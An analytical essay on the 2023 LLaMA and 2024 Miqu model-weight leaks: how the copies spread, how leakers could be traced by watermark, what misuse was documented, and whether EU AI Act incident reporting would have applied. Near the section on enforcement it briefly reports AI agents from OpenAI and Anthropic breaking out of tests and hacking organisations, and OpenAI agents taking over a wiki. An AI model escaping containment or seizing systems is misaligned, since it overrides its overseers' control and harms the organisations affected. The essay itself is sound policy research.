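Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite both the LLaMA and the Mistral leaks as reasons to want watermarks that identify the licensee. They argue that proving ownership shows that somebody infringed a licence but not which licensee did it. Their method gives each licensee a code, for example eight digits from 0 to 5. The owner trains a small set of changes to the weights for each possible digit in each position, 48 in all, and merges the eight that spell out the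 licensee's code into that licensee's copy. In principle, the 48 sets are enough for about 1.7 million codes. A secret phrase for each position makes the model send its input to a particular group of experts, and the choice of group reveals the digit. In experiments, they named the right licensee up to 100% of the time when they had the weights, and at least 98.8% of the time from the model's outputs alone.

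Mistral cannot have used this method, which came almost three years later and doesn't work on a model without experts. Mensch gave no details of the method Mistral did use. He didn't say whether each customer's copy had its own mark, or whether Mistral had found the mark in the leaked files.

He did know within three days that a customer's employee was responsible, and a separate mark for each customer would partly explain how. But the customer might have admitted the leak, or perhaps only one customer had received this version. Even a perfect customer-specific mark would have identified only the company, unless each employee had a separate copy, so Mistral must have learned or inferred in some other way that the leaker was an employee.

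It is also unclear whether the watermark survived. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's page, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantised version, though the smaller files might be further reductions of it. Neither Mensch nor anyone else from Mistral confirmed this.

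The question was sensible because quantising rounds every weight, which can erase a pattern made of changes smaller than the rounding. Further training can also remove a mark. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023) proposed hiding marks in the gap between a model's full-precision and quantised weights, but found that more training on the same data easily removed them. Such a mark might identify the first leaked file but be missing from later models derived from it.

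### Mistral's response

Mistral is not publicly known to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the model's description, titled "Might consider attribution". The description grew from 491 bytes to 8.53 kilobytes when the edit was applied. Since an outsider's edit needs approval from someone who controls the page, miqudev presumably accepted it. One commenter called it "the funniest pull request of all time", and the exchange drew 106 comments, according to Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch* profile page.

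Mistral may have privately asked for the model to be removed, but any such request evidently failed. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported the day after Mensch's post that the company appeared to have no plans to remove the model. All three files were still on miqudev's page about a year later. The only known request for removal came from an ordinary user, who thought that leaving Miqu up would discourage companies from sharing their work. Other users refused to support the request, and one promised to upload the files again if they disappeared.

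Mensch didn't explain the restraint. Mistral had already moved on to newer models, and he used the same post to tell people to "stay tuned" for more. A takedown would also have relied on the same doubtful copyright in weights that Meta had asserted over LLaMA, and this time Meta had done most of the training behind those weights. Demirkol saw the joke as a possible new approach to leaks, in which companies ask for acknowledgement instead of going to court. One case involving an outdated model is weak evidence for that, and Mistral might have reacted differently to a leak of its best model.

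One user in the attribution discussion objected to the general amusement, arguing that Miqu was an early-access model that might have faults Mistral had not yet found or fixed, and that the company had never judged it fit for the public.

Mistral did not publicly name the customer or the employee. Neither Mensch's post nor the press coverage of it mentions a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or a dismissal. Mistral may have dealt with the customer privately. Their contract, which would show what the customer had promised, is not public.

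### Who could have known first

The Miqu leak involved more parties than the LLaMA leak. Meta made the base model, Mistral retrained it and supplied it to a customer, an employee of that customer leaked it, and Hugging Face hosted the leaked weights.

The employee knew first. The customer could have known next, if it kept records of who copied the files or if a colleague recognised them online. It was probably the only company in the chain that could have noticed before the upload. But a duty that applies only to developers would not require the customer to tell anyone, so Mistral would have had to rely on whatever its contract required.

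Hugging Face had the files from the moment of upload but had no obvious way of knowing what they were. The "Safe" label on its page refers to a scan for malicious code and doesn't show who owns the weights. The uploader's description mentioned Mistral's prompt format, but so did the descriptions of many legitimate models.

Mistral probably knew about the leak before Mensch's post. By the afternoon of 31 January he could describe the leaker's employer, so somebody at the company must already have recognised the model and looked into its source. That could have taken an hour or most of the three days. Public speculation had connected the files with Mistral by 30 January at the latest, so the company had reason to check them at least a day before it said anything. If European rules on AI models had required anyone in this chain to report the leak, it would most likely have been Mistral.

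Meta had the least to learn from the leak, because it had published Llama 2's weights six months earlier and the part of Miqu that was still secret belonged to Mistral.

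## How the leaks were noticed, how copies spread and what harm followed

Both leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly. There is no public evidence that either company detected its leak first through internal monitoring.

Internal monitoring could hardly have detected either leak, because both probably started on computers the developer did not control. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), advises developers to keep every copy on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access, but they cannot do this with copies they have already handed over.

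Shortly after the leak, strangers began using the exposed link to download from Meta's server. This gave Meta one chance to notice something itself, but it is unclear whether anyone there saw the traffic.

### Secret theft

These two cases are poor evidence about secret theft. Someone who steals weights to use or sell them has reason to keep quiet, and the owner may not notice because it still has its own files. Each company took three days to acknowledge its leak, which shows roughly how fast a company reacts to a public posting. A hidden theft could go unnoticed for far longer. If a rule counts its reporting deadline from when the company learns of the theft, the count might never start.

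By contrast, an intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 became public only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it in a story reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023, the month after LLaMA leaked and about 15 months before the story, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to two people familiar with the incident, the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

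The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so this was not a weight leak, and a rule limited to weights would not have covered it. But the breach is a better guide than LLaMA or Miqu to what a company might do when nobody outside knows. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but no authority had the chance to check. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

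Insiders can also steal secretly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The secrets included hardware designs and software for training advanced models, which are valuable but not weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked in at least one known case and arguably two, presumably meaning LLaMA and Miqu. These statements can both be true if "theft" means a break-in and "leak" includes a lawful holder passing on a copy. Neither count would include an undiscovered theft.

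The damage from a secret theft might also be worse. According to the same 2026 report, closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, which makes them attractive targets. LLaMA, by contrast, was a research model that Meta was giving away, and Miqu was an old model that Mistral had already replaced.

### Counting copies of LLaMA

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights. BitTorrent has no central server that would record every complete download. Presser told The Verge, in the interview that shawwn published, that he assumed thousands of people had used the copy he put on Cloudflare. His only evidence was that his post announcing the copy had more than 140,000 views, and most people who view a post do not download 235 gigabytes.

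The figures from GitHub are exact, but they concern Presser's download script, not the weights. GitHub removed 403 repositories, and 4,143 users bookmarked the script by starring shawwn's llama-dl. Some of those users may have downloaded nothing, and other people could have downloaded the torrent without visiting GitHub.

The dates when people could run the model are better documented. By 5 March, two days after the posting, a user of the discussion site Hacker News was running the largest LLaMA model on a single A100 processor, rented for $1.50 an hour. The user had stored each weight in one byte instead of two, which cut the model to about 65 gigabytes, small enough for the A100's 80 gigabytes of memory. shawwn quotes the user's comment in the notes to llama-dl.

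Many early users thought LLaMA was bad. Presser blamed Meta's sample code for generating text, which did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing the settings, he found the model close to GPT-3, and on 7 March he pointed other people to the fix. An honest report to an authority in the first three days could therefore easily have understated what the leaked model could do.

The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which could run LLaMA on a laptop. By 11 March, eight days after the posting, the software developer Simon Willison had the smallest model working, as he reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*. Gerganov's script had reduced it to 4 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits. Willison wrote in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* that readers could apply to Meta for the weights or get them by BitTorrent through the "cheeky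 pull request" on Meta's own GitHub page.

Researchers also trained LLaMA further. In mid-March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version that followed instructions. The team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers trained from LLaMA at the end of March, spread much further. In *On the Origin of LLMs*, Gao and Gao (2023) collected download figures for 15,821 text-generating models on Hugging Face on 18 July 2023. One of the smaller Vicuna models ranked fifth, with 1.02 million downloads.

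Meta released Llama 2 on the day of this snapshot, so the snapshot shows the LLaMA family almost entirely before that open release. Gao and Gao found "llama" in 475 model names, "vicuna" in 238 and "alpaca" in 190. The counts can overlap, because one name can contain two of the words. They also include models such as OpenLLaMA, which other researchers trained from scratch on the same design, and miss derivative models with unrelated names. As a rough estimate, the family had grown to several hundred models within 20 weeks of the leak.

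But those models did not necessarily come from the leak. Approved researchers could build on LLaMA too, and some developers tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their model and the original. A file of these differences is usually called a "delta", a word that appears in 52 of the names. Using a delta meant adding it to the original weights, and it worked equally well with Meta's copy and the leaked one.

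Later counts are even harder to connect to the leak. As of February 2025, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* classified 69 of its 1,018 models as first-generation LLaMA, 223 as Llama 2 and 217 only as "llama". The paper covered only a selection of models, but the counts suggest that the openly released Llama 2 had overtaken the leaked generation by a wide margin.

### Miqu's conversion and its derivatives

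miqudev posted only quantised copies of Miqu, which are awkward to train further with standard tools. The user 152334H, in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, solved this by converting the largest file back to 16 bits per weight. The conversion could not restore the precision that Mistral's model had lost, just as writing 0.33 as 0.3300 does not bring back the missing digits of one third. But it put the weights into a format that people could easily train and combine with other models.

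In its catalogue entry *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), the hosting company Featherless dates the conversion to 30 January, two days after the leak and a day before Mensch confirmed it. 152334H mentions another conversion, in which the user alpindale had arranged some of the numbers wrongly. VentureBeat quoted Labonne recommending 152334H's version and predicting that further-trained versions might soon outperform GPT-4.

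By April 2025, Hugging Face listed 102 models as based directly on 152334H's conversion. These were 50 merges (models that combine the weights of two or more others), 25 versions with further training, 14 new quantised copies and 13 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. Merges were the most common derivative even though 152334H had attached a licence that prohibited merging without permission. Someone who had only converted Mistral's weights probably could not impose such a condition.

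A merged model can contain most of a leaked model under another name. On the page for *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, the user wolfram describes merging Miqu with another derivative of Llama 2 by alternating blocks of their layers. The published recipe uses 76 of Miqu's 80 layers in a merged model with 137 layers. The page carries a warning that the model is based on "a leaked asset" and has no licence.

Converting or merging leaked weights makes a leak harder to contain. A website can automatically find exact copies of a file by comparing digital fingerprints, but these changes alter the fingerprint. If an authority had given websites the fingerprints of miqudev's files on 28 January, by 30 January the list would have missed the version that many people went on to build on.

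Hugging Face's download counters show that Miqu remained in use, but not how fast it spread. In April 2025 the original page had 712 downloads in the past month, according to the listing on mrfakename's profile, and 152334H's conversion had 354. A merge called Midnight-Miqu was much more popular, with about 8,940 monthly downloads in October 2025, according to synergy-float's profile. Hugging Face's *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF* reproduces a note in which the merge's creator warned that all models derived from Miqu were suitable only for personal use, but added that Mistral had been "cool about it so far".

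These counters record downloads, and one person or automated system can download a model many times. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) also notes that the site does not break down past downloads by date. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many people downloaded Miqu in the three days before Mistral acknowledged the leak. Hugging Face may have that information in its records, which would make it a useful source for any authority that received a report.

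### Download times and hardware

The time a download takes is the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection. A fast home connection might carry 100 megabits a second, which is 12.5 megabytes because a byte has eight bits. For the largest LLaMA model, with 65.2 billion weights at two bytes each:

130.4 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 12.5 × 10^6 bytes per second ≈ 10,400 seconds, or 2.9 hours

The table repeats the calculation for other files and for a connection ten times faster. The last two rows use a round figure of one trillion weights to represent a very large open-weight model of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had already published a model of about that size, Kimi K2, in July 2025, so some newer models may be larger and take proportionally longer.

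| Files | Size | Time at 100 megabits/s | Time at 1,000 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B at four bits per weight | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Miqu, smallest file | 25.5 GB | 34 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Miqu, largest file | 48.8 GB | 65 minutes | 7 minutes |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes |
| All four LLaMA models | 235 GB | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| One trillion weights at four bits each | 500 GB | 11 hours | 67 minutes |
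| One trillion weights at eight bits each | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Actual downloads of LLaMA were in this range. On 4 March, Presser measured the torrent at about 11 megabytes a second, a speed at which the full set would take six hours to download. Downloading it from Meta's server took him 19 minutes and 21 seconds, according to an early version of shawwn's notes. His Cloudflare copy took 98 minutes.

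A home computer can download even a model with a trillion weights in less than a day, so a reporting deadline of several days cannot prevent the first copies or the second and third rounds of copying that follow.

Slow connections can, however, protect weights that are still inside a company. Nevo and colleagues suggest physically limiting the bandwidth between the systems that hold weights and the outside world. At one megabit a second, copying the trillion-weight model at eight bits per weight would take about 93 days, so the company would have a much better chance of noticing the theft. This would not have helped with LLaMA or Miqu, because the leakers already had their copies.

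Anyone with a large enough disk can store a model's files and pass them on, but running the model at a reasonable speed normally requires enough fast memory to hold all the weights. The smallest LLaMA model, at 4 gigabytes, fits on an ordinary laptop. Miqu's smallest file is slightly too big for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, a common size for the best consumer cards, but two such cards or a desktop with plenty of ordinary memory could handle it. The trillion-weight model would need at least 13 A100s with 80 gigabytes each at eight bits per weight, or at least seven at four bits, plus somewhat more memory for the calculations themselves.

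That hardware is too expensive for most people to buy, but not to rent. At the 2023 price of $1.50 an hour for an A100, eight would cost $12 an hour. The hardware requirements would keep a leaked trillion-weight model off most home computers, but they would not stop a company, a criminal group or a determined individual from renting the machines to run it.

### Documented misuse

Publicly documented misuse of the leaked LLaMA copy is sparse and mostly minor. In June 2023 the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) cited one example of misuse, in which people used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. That deceives other users, but it is much less serious than the fraud and malware the senators feared. The senators also cited Alpaca, whose public demonstration Stanford took down soon after launch, but the takedown doesn't show that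 anyone misused the leak. They attributed it to incorrect and troubling answers, though the headline of the article they cited also mentions rising costs.

Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega maintained he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If he had, Meta's approval process failed to prevent this misuse, which did not depend on the leak.

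Criminals were using language models by then. *Malla* (2024) examined 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and identified 14 malicious services that ran on language models. Some such services use uncensored models, which lack safeguards against harmful requests. Lin, Li and colleagues later searched for these models on Hugging Face in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). They started from a small labelled set, traced which models and datasets each model came from, and identified 11,598 models as uncensored. They checked a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored. They also found 52 web applications that used uncensored models for purposes including sexual role-play, hacking and writing malicious code.

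The timing of these uploads suggests that the LLaMA leak may have contributed to them. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models started to increase in April 2023, the month after the leak, and one of their examples, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, descends from the first LLaMA. But the number of models of every kind was growing quickly then, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the open release of Llama 2 may explain why so many of the uncensored models they found are Llama models. The most downloaded uncensored model in the study, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral 7B, which Mistral had published deliberately.

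There seems to be no publicly documented crime or attack that used Miqu. A lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none took place, for Miqu or for LLaMA. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, and a victim who receives a fraudulent message usually cannot tell which model wrote it.

### ChatBIT and the effect of Llama 2

ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot, is the most serious case that people might connect with the LLaMA leak. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had adapted one of Meta's models to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

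Accounts differ on which model they used. The Reuters story, as published in The Japan Times (2024), gives the base model as "Llama 2 13B". The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B", which could mean the first generation or be a loose name for the second. Both generations had a 13-billion-weight version, so the size does not show which one was used.

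ChatBIT seems more likely to have used Llama 2 than the first LLaMA, since The Japan Times names Llama 2 and that model had been available for almost a year when the paper appeared. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, so in that case the leak played no part. Even if the researchers used the first LLaMA, they could have switched to Llama 2 at no cost. Meta's licence for its open models prohibits military use, so ChatBIT is better evidence that a licence cannot control published weights than that the leak helped China's armed forces.

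The same difficulty affects almost any claim that the LLaMA leak caused later harm. Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the leak. Until then, the torrent gave people without Meta's approval something they could not easily get elsewhere, though the competing open model Falcon was reducing that advantage by the end of May. After 18 July, someone who wanted a model for fraud or propaganda could easily download a newer one from the same family. Harm after that date might still have involved the leaked copy, but it would probably have happened without the leak.

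Investigators who obtained a misused model's weights could compare them with those of known models, as Zhu and colleagues did for Miqu, to find out whether it descended from the first LLaMA or from Llama 2, but not whether its builder had started with the leaked copy or an approved one. Di Ferrante found that the leaked files matched the official version, so Meta had apparently not marked each recipient's copy.

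Models are easier to trace to the Miqu leak than to the LLaMA leak, but harm is just as hard to attribute. Mistral never published Miqu, so any model derived from it almost certainly depends on the leak. But because Llama 2 and Mixtral were already public, the leak can be responsible only for harm that Miqu made possible and those models did not. Nobody has documented any such harm.

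## The European rules and their five-day deadline

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, with the exfiltration of weights given as an example. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and the code came out in July 2025, so neither could have applied to the LLaMA or Miqu leaks.

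### The duty and the deadlines

The duty is in Article 55 of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many different tasks, as both leaked models could. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the duty requires the provider to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The provider is normally the company that developed the model. It reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

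This duty is separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 mentions the Article 55 duty but does not address it.

The Act does not turn "without undue delay" into a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. In the final text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website, Measure 9.3 sets these deadlines for a first report:

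| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The five-day period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough to start it. The days are presumably calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" for some other deadlines.

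The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Dates can be approximate, and the company can note what it doesn't know yet. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A case could be closed even though nobody can recall leaked weights, because an incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the related risks.

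### What is enforceable, and who has signed

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments that received final approval on 29 June 2026 changed other dates in the Act (Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network*, 2026) but did not delay enforcement of the rules on models.

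The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson insisted that the Commission had so far only asked for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

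Mistral has signed the Code. Kroet (2025) named it among the first 26 or so signatories, and it is still on the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta is not on the list. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, citing legal uncertainties and measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). A year later Meta agreed to sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026).

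If one of its models with systemic risk leaked today, Mistral would find it hard to defend reporting the leak on the eighth day, because the Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta has the same legal duty but never accepted the five-day limit, so it could argue that eight days involved no undue delay. That argument might not succeed, since the AI Office, according to Mätzler, expects companies that have not signed to comply with the Code's chapters in some other way.

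### First pass: the compute threshold

As written, the rules would not have required a report of either leak, because both models were trained with too little compute. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Training the largest LLaMA model took an estimated 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5.5% of that threshold. Training Llama 2, the base of Miqu, took about 8.4% of it.

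Mistral's retraining would also count toward the total for Miqu. On the usual estimate, the number of extra tokens needed to reach the threshold is:

(10^25 − 8.4 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 22 × 10^12 tokens

Miqu was certainly below the threshold. Mistral had at most ten weeks, and to process 22 trillion tokens in that time it would have needed about 10,000 A100s running at the speed Meta's processors reached when training LLaMA. That is five times as many as Meta used for its largest LLaMA model. Mistral would have needed fewer newer chips, but still thousands.

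The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act's test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. When LLaMA leaked, its largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4, which was clearly better, until eleven days later. The Commission could have argued for designating LLaMA in early March 2023, but it would have had little basis for designating Miqu in January 2024, when GPT-4 had been out for ten months.

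In practice, designation would have come too late for LLaMA. Meta had announced the model only a week before the leak, and the Commission would have had to notice, assess and designate it within that week. A designation after the leak might have made Meta report later incidents, but probably not the leak itself.

Meta could also have argued that the Act did not apply to LLaMA, because the Act exempts research activities and Meta offered LLaMA only for non-commercial research. The scope of this exemption is already disputed. Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubted whether the Act covered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because both happened during testing. Meta's argument would have been weaker in one respect, because it had sent LLaMA to people outside the company. Mistral could hardly have used the exemption, because it was supplying Miqu to customers.

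### Which company was Miqu's provider

It is less clear who would have had to report Miqu, because Meta trained the base model and Mistral modified it. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use a rule of thumb for this. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Miqu, a third would have been:

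(8.4 × 10^23) ÷ 3 = 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

(2.8 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 0.67 × 10^12 tokens

The threshold is a third of Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens, or about 0.67 trillion, since the number of weights didn't change. Mistral could have trained on that many tokens in ten weeks with roughly 300 A100s, so it may well have crossed the threshold. It was the provider of Miqu if it added 750 billion tokens, but not if it added 500 billion.

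If Mistral had counted as Miqu's provider, it still would not have had to report incidents, because even with 750 billion added tokens, the model's total training compute would have been about 12% of the threshold for systemic risk. Mistral would have had only the lighter documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

The one-third rule matters more when the leaked model is larger. Suppose a company licenses a model with systemic risk from its developer, trains it a little further and supplies the result to customers, one of whom leaks it. The company would know most about the leak, but under the rule it wouldn't have to report it. The original developer would, and it might first hear of the leak from the press. The Code partly addresses this, because signatories promise to make it easier for companies that modify or build on their models to report incidents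 to them or to the AI Office. But a company that hasn't signed the Code and isn't a provider doesn't have to use that channel.

### Second pass: whether passing on a copy is a breach

Even if both models had been in scope and Meta had signed the Code, as Mistral did, the companies would have had to report the leaks within five days only if these counted as serious cybersecurity breaches.

The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer, "from their secure storage by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Neither leaker had permission to transfer the weights, so it makes sense to treat both as unauthorised actors. A company could argue that they were authorised because they had permission to hold the weights. But the same argument would apply to an engineer who had permission to use an employer's weights and copied them from its server to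 sell, and hardly anyone would deny that this is exfiltration. The Code also treats people with access as a possible threat, and its definition of insider threats includes accidental leakage.

The words "secure storage" are a bigger obstacle. The person who posted LLaMA already had a copy outside Meta's systems, perhaps on an ordinary computer, and Meta had no evident control over how recipients stored the files. Miqu fits the definition somewhat better. If the customer kept the model on a protected server, its employee took the weights out of secure storage, and the definition does not require that the storage belong to the developer.

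Strangers also used the exposed download link to take LLaMA's weights from Meta's own server without permission. These downloads closely match the definition, so Meta might have had to report them even if the original upload did not count.

The Code could also cover breaches other than exfiltration. Its glossary explains that "including" introduces examples and not a complete list, so an authority could treat the upload as another kind of cybersecurity breach. But "accidental model leakage" and "unauthorised releases" would describe both leaks much better. Recital 115 of the Act, which DATUREX's *Recital 115* reproduces, lists both among the things a provider's security should take into account, and the Code's security commitment also covers unauthorised releases. Neither phrase appears in the reporting deadlines, and a company could argue that the drafters left them out on purpose.

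The Code's wording on quantised copies is more helpful. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, and the rules apply to whichever version is relevant, so Mistral could not have avoided reporting the Miqu leak on the ground that only quantised copies had leaked.

### Whether a leak is serious enough

A company might accept that a leak was a cybersecurity breach but deny that it was a "serious incident". The Act defines that term by a list of resulting harms, essentially those in the other three rows of the table of deadlines, and a cybersecurity breach is not on the list. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term the Act defines.

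On a strict reading, the five-day deadline would apply to a leak only if it also led to one of the listed harms. Neither leak obviously did. Nobody is known to have died or fallen ill, and infrastructure kept working. Mistral might have claimed serious harm to its property, but Miqu was an old model, and Meta was giving LLaMA away.

This reading would make the Code's mention of exfiltration almost useless, because the theft of weights rarely causes death or physical damage within days. The drafters presumably wanted such thefts reported before they caused harm. The Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board approved the Code as an adequate way to comply. These are good reasons to read the duty more broadly, though a company that wanted to avoid reporting could still rely on the strict reading. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents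 among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

Companies have handled this uncertainty in different ways, and OpenAI has filed a report in one case but not in another. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* commented that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found that this episode didn't clearly match any of the harms listed in the Act.

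Hennis suggests that a clause in the Code makes such cautious reports easier, because signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That would probably have encouraged Mistral to report Miqu, since its chief executive publicly confirmed the leak. Meta would not say whether the LLaMA files were genuine, so it seems more likely to have used any available argument against reporting.

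A leak that did not qualify as a serious incident could still be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no separate deadline for near misses, but a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its risk report for the model. The AI Office must get access to the new version within five business days of its approval. The Code requires only that the signatory finish the update in a reasonable time, so the AI Office might learn of the leak weeks later.

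### Due dates and what the AI Office could have done

If both leaks had been reportable, the deadlines would have fallen on these dates. The second row gives the due date for a first report if the leak counted only as serious harm to property. The third gives the latest date for a first update if the company sent its five-day report on the last possible day.

| Report | LLaMA, from posting | LLaMA, from acknowledgement | Miqu, from posting | Miqu, from acknowledgement |
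|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 8 March 2023 | 11 March 2023 | 2 February 2024 | 5 February 2024 |
| Harm to property, 15 days | 18 March 2023 | 21 March 2023 | 12 February 2024 | 15 February 2024 |
| First update, 4 weeks after the five-day report | 5 April 2023 | 8 April 2023 | 1 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 |

The Code's deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the dates counted from posting are the earliest possible deadlines. Both companies would probably have learned of the leaks quickly if they had followed the Code, because signatories promise to look for incidents in media reports and on social media, and both leaks were visible on public websites from the first day.

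Reports of the leaks would have gone to the AI Office, which did not exist when LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and was not yet operating when Miqu leaked. National authorities might have received copies, most likely in Ireland for Meta, which has its European headquarters there, and in France for Mistral.

None of these dates is early enough to stop the first copies. By 11 March 2023, the later due date for LLaMA, Willison had the smallest model running on a laptop, and by 2 February 2024 people already had a version of Miqu that they could easily train further.

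The AI Office's powers would not have helped much with the copies either, because they apply to providers. Fining Meta or Mistral would not have removed any files. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market or have it withdrawn, but this would not have affected the people sharing LLaMA on BitTorrent, because they were not selling it.

A report could still have given the AI Office facts that the public never got. Meta could have said which applicant's link was in the torrent, when the link stopped working and how many people had used it. The office might also have asked why Meta had not tried to remove the Cloudflare copy, which Meta's later notice to GitHub did not mention. Mistral could have said which customer was responsible, how many others had the model and whether the watermark had survived. The office could then have pressed both companies to tighten their controls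 before they shared their next models. The Act's confidentiality rules would have limited what the office could publish or pass on, including to governments outside the EU.

The Code's list of report contents does not explicitly require most of this. The list was written with harmful model behaviour in mind, and the final report must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, but no output of LLaMA or Miqu led to its leak. A company would have to put the useful facts under "chain of events", and could omit many of them without breaking any explicit requirement.

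### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect model weights against theft and unauthorised release. It exempts any model that is less capable than one people can already download. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than what is freely available.

The exemption applies only to "this Commitment". Incident reporting comes under Commitment 9, which has no similar clause, so a signatory could be exempt from protecting a model but still have to report its theft.

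The exemption could nevertheless weaken the reporting duty indirectly. Exfiltration means taking weights out of secure storage, and a company may not keep an exempt model in secure storage, so a leak might not count. The company could also argue that a leak cannot be serious if a better model is already free. This argument is reasonable for risks to the public, but a leak may also reveal weak security, which might extend to the company's better models.

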